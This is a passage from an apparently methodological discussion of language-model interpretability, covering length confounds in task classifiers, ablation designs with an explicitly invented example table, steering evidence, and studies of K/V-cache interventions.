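The classifier may also use expected response length. Di Cicco stopped each response after 1,024 tokens, so tasks that need long programs were more likely to fail. Merzouk and colleagues found that the state at the last prompt token predicts response length. Removing prompt length would leave much of that information in place. Raising the limit, or comparing the classifier with one given the actual response length, would test this explanation.

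### What evidence of functional specialisation would add

A signal that remains after adjusting for length shows that the states differ, but not that the model has components specialised for one kind of task. Ablation (removing or disabling a component) tests for such specialisation more directly. An invented example shows the pattern to look for, with accuracy in per cent on code and mathematics prompts of 150 tokens each.

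| Heads removed | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Set A | 50 | 78 |
| Set B | 79 | 52 |
| Random heads, same number | 77 | 77 |

The results from set A alone could be explained by code being easier to disrupt than mathematics. Set B makes this unlikely, because removing it impairs mathematics and barely affects code. Removing the random heads shows how much damage to expect from removing any heads. Responses should also be similar in length, since a longer response gives an ablation more chances to cause an error.

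Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) report three attention heads that control persona and style, a possible example of this kind of specialisation. To show that the heads are specialised, researchers would also need to find that removing them leaves other abilities intact at the same prompt length.

Changing a representation shows that the model uses it only if the model's behaviour also changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that erasing truth-related directions from a model's states reduced the detection of false statements to chance. This shows that the detector depended on those directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. Pushing the states along such directions, called steering, changed hallucination rates by 9.1 percentage points in six models, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

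*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that, after changes to the K/V cache, a model's internal representation could match a target persona without the text expressing it. The study measured expression by counting phrases typical of the persona in responses of up to 50 tokens. Similar internal states are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

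Prompt length can also affect ablation results. *Probing the Prompt KV Cache* (Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the prompt's stored keys and values at different layers and stages of generation, and found that the model could do without mainly the chat template rather than the prompt's content. A 20-token prompt may be mostly template, while a 400-token one is mostly content, so the same replacement could do more damage to the longer prompt whatever its task. Repeating an ablation at two or more lengths in each category would separate this effect from specialisation.
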